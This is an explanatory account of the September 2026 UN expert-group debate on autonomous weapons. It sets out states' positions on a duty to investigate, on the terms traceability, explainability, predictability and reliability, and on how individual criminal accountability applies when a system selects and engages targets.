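States disagreed over the requirement to investigate when the expert group discussed it on 2 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia called it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and wanted to delete it. The United States said the requirement turned a good practice into an obligation. Pakistan answered that the mechanisms were explicitly internal, that each state could choose their form, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The chair shortened the paragraph the next day to avoid dictating how states should organise themselves.

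Delegates argued at greater length about predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The December text had omitted all four terms, and the chair later restored them. The group had no agreed definitions for them. Roughly, a weapon is traceable if people can reconstruct what it did and which human decisions led to it, and explainable if they can find out why its software produced a particular result.

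Pakistan argued that without these two qualities, nobody could investigate a strike effectively or hold individuals accountable for it. Brazil agreed that they were fundamental to accountability. Italy added that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps people find and correct its biases.

Russia said it was unclear what the concepts meant or how states would apply them, but offered to work on definitions. India was willing to discuss "predictable" and "reliable", but not "explainable" and "traceable" in their existing form. It said they were not terms of IHL and that nobody really knew what they would require of designers. Israel had similar concerns. China wanted to keep only "reliable", partly to avoid interference in domestic affairs.

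The objection about definitions is fair, but states could have fixed the problem. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons defines "feasible precautions", also a rather vague phrase, in one sentence. Norway argued that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept and that these four concepts were clear enough as a starting point for future work.

France supported the terms but said that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary for weapons that use machine learning. The lorry case supports this view. Investigators would need traceability to learn which software version the munition carried and who had accepted the risk. They could do without a full explanation of the neural network, since they could test it on 200 pictures of weather-radar lorries and count its mistakes.

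The ICRC defended all four terms for a different reason. It argued that the terms, together with the ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On this view, the terms matter before an attack as well as after it.

Türkiye accepted that individuals are criminally responsible for international crimes, but said the law is unsettled on how this responsibility applies when a system identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. Türkiye was unsure which individual would be responsible, or on what factual basis. It therefore wanted the text to say that states "should ensure" individual accountability, although it could accept "must uphold".

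The chair replied that the draft included terms such as traceability because of this difficulty. Traceable records can show that the programme manager read the annex and approved the munition anyway. States or courts would still have to decide whether accepting a known gap in training data makes someone criminally reckless.

Bangladesh insisted on the word "must" and said that autonomy must never become a "legal shield", but added that commanders, programmers, operators and manufacturers would not be automatically liable and that the usual elements of a crime would still have to be present. Chile made the same point. Canada suggested saying that states "must take measures to ensure" individual accountability, because the existing wording could seem to require them to guarantee an outcome.

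According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that he had clarified what the disputed concepts required. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) notes that the adopted report nevertheless dropped all four concepts. If their supporters propose them again, Russia's offer to work on definitions would be a sensible place to start.
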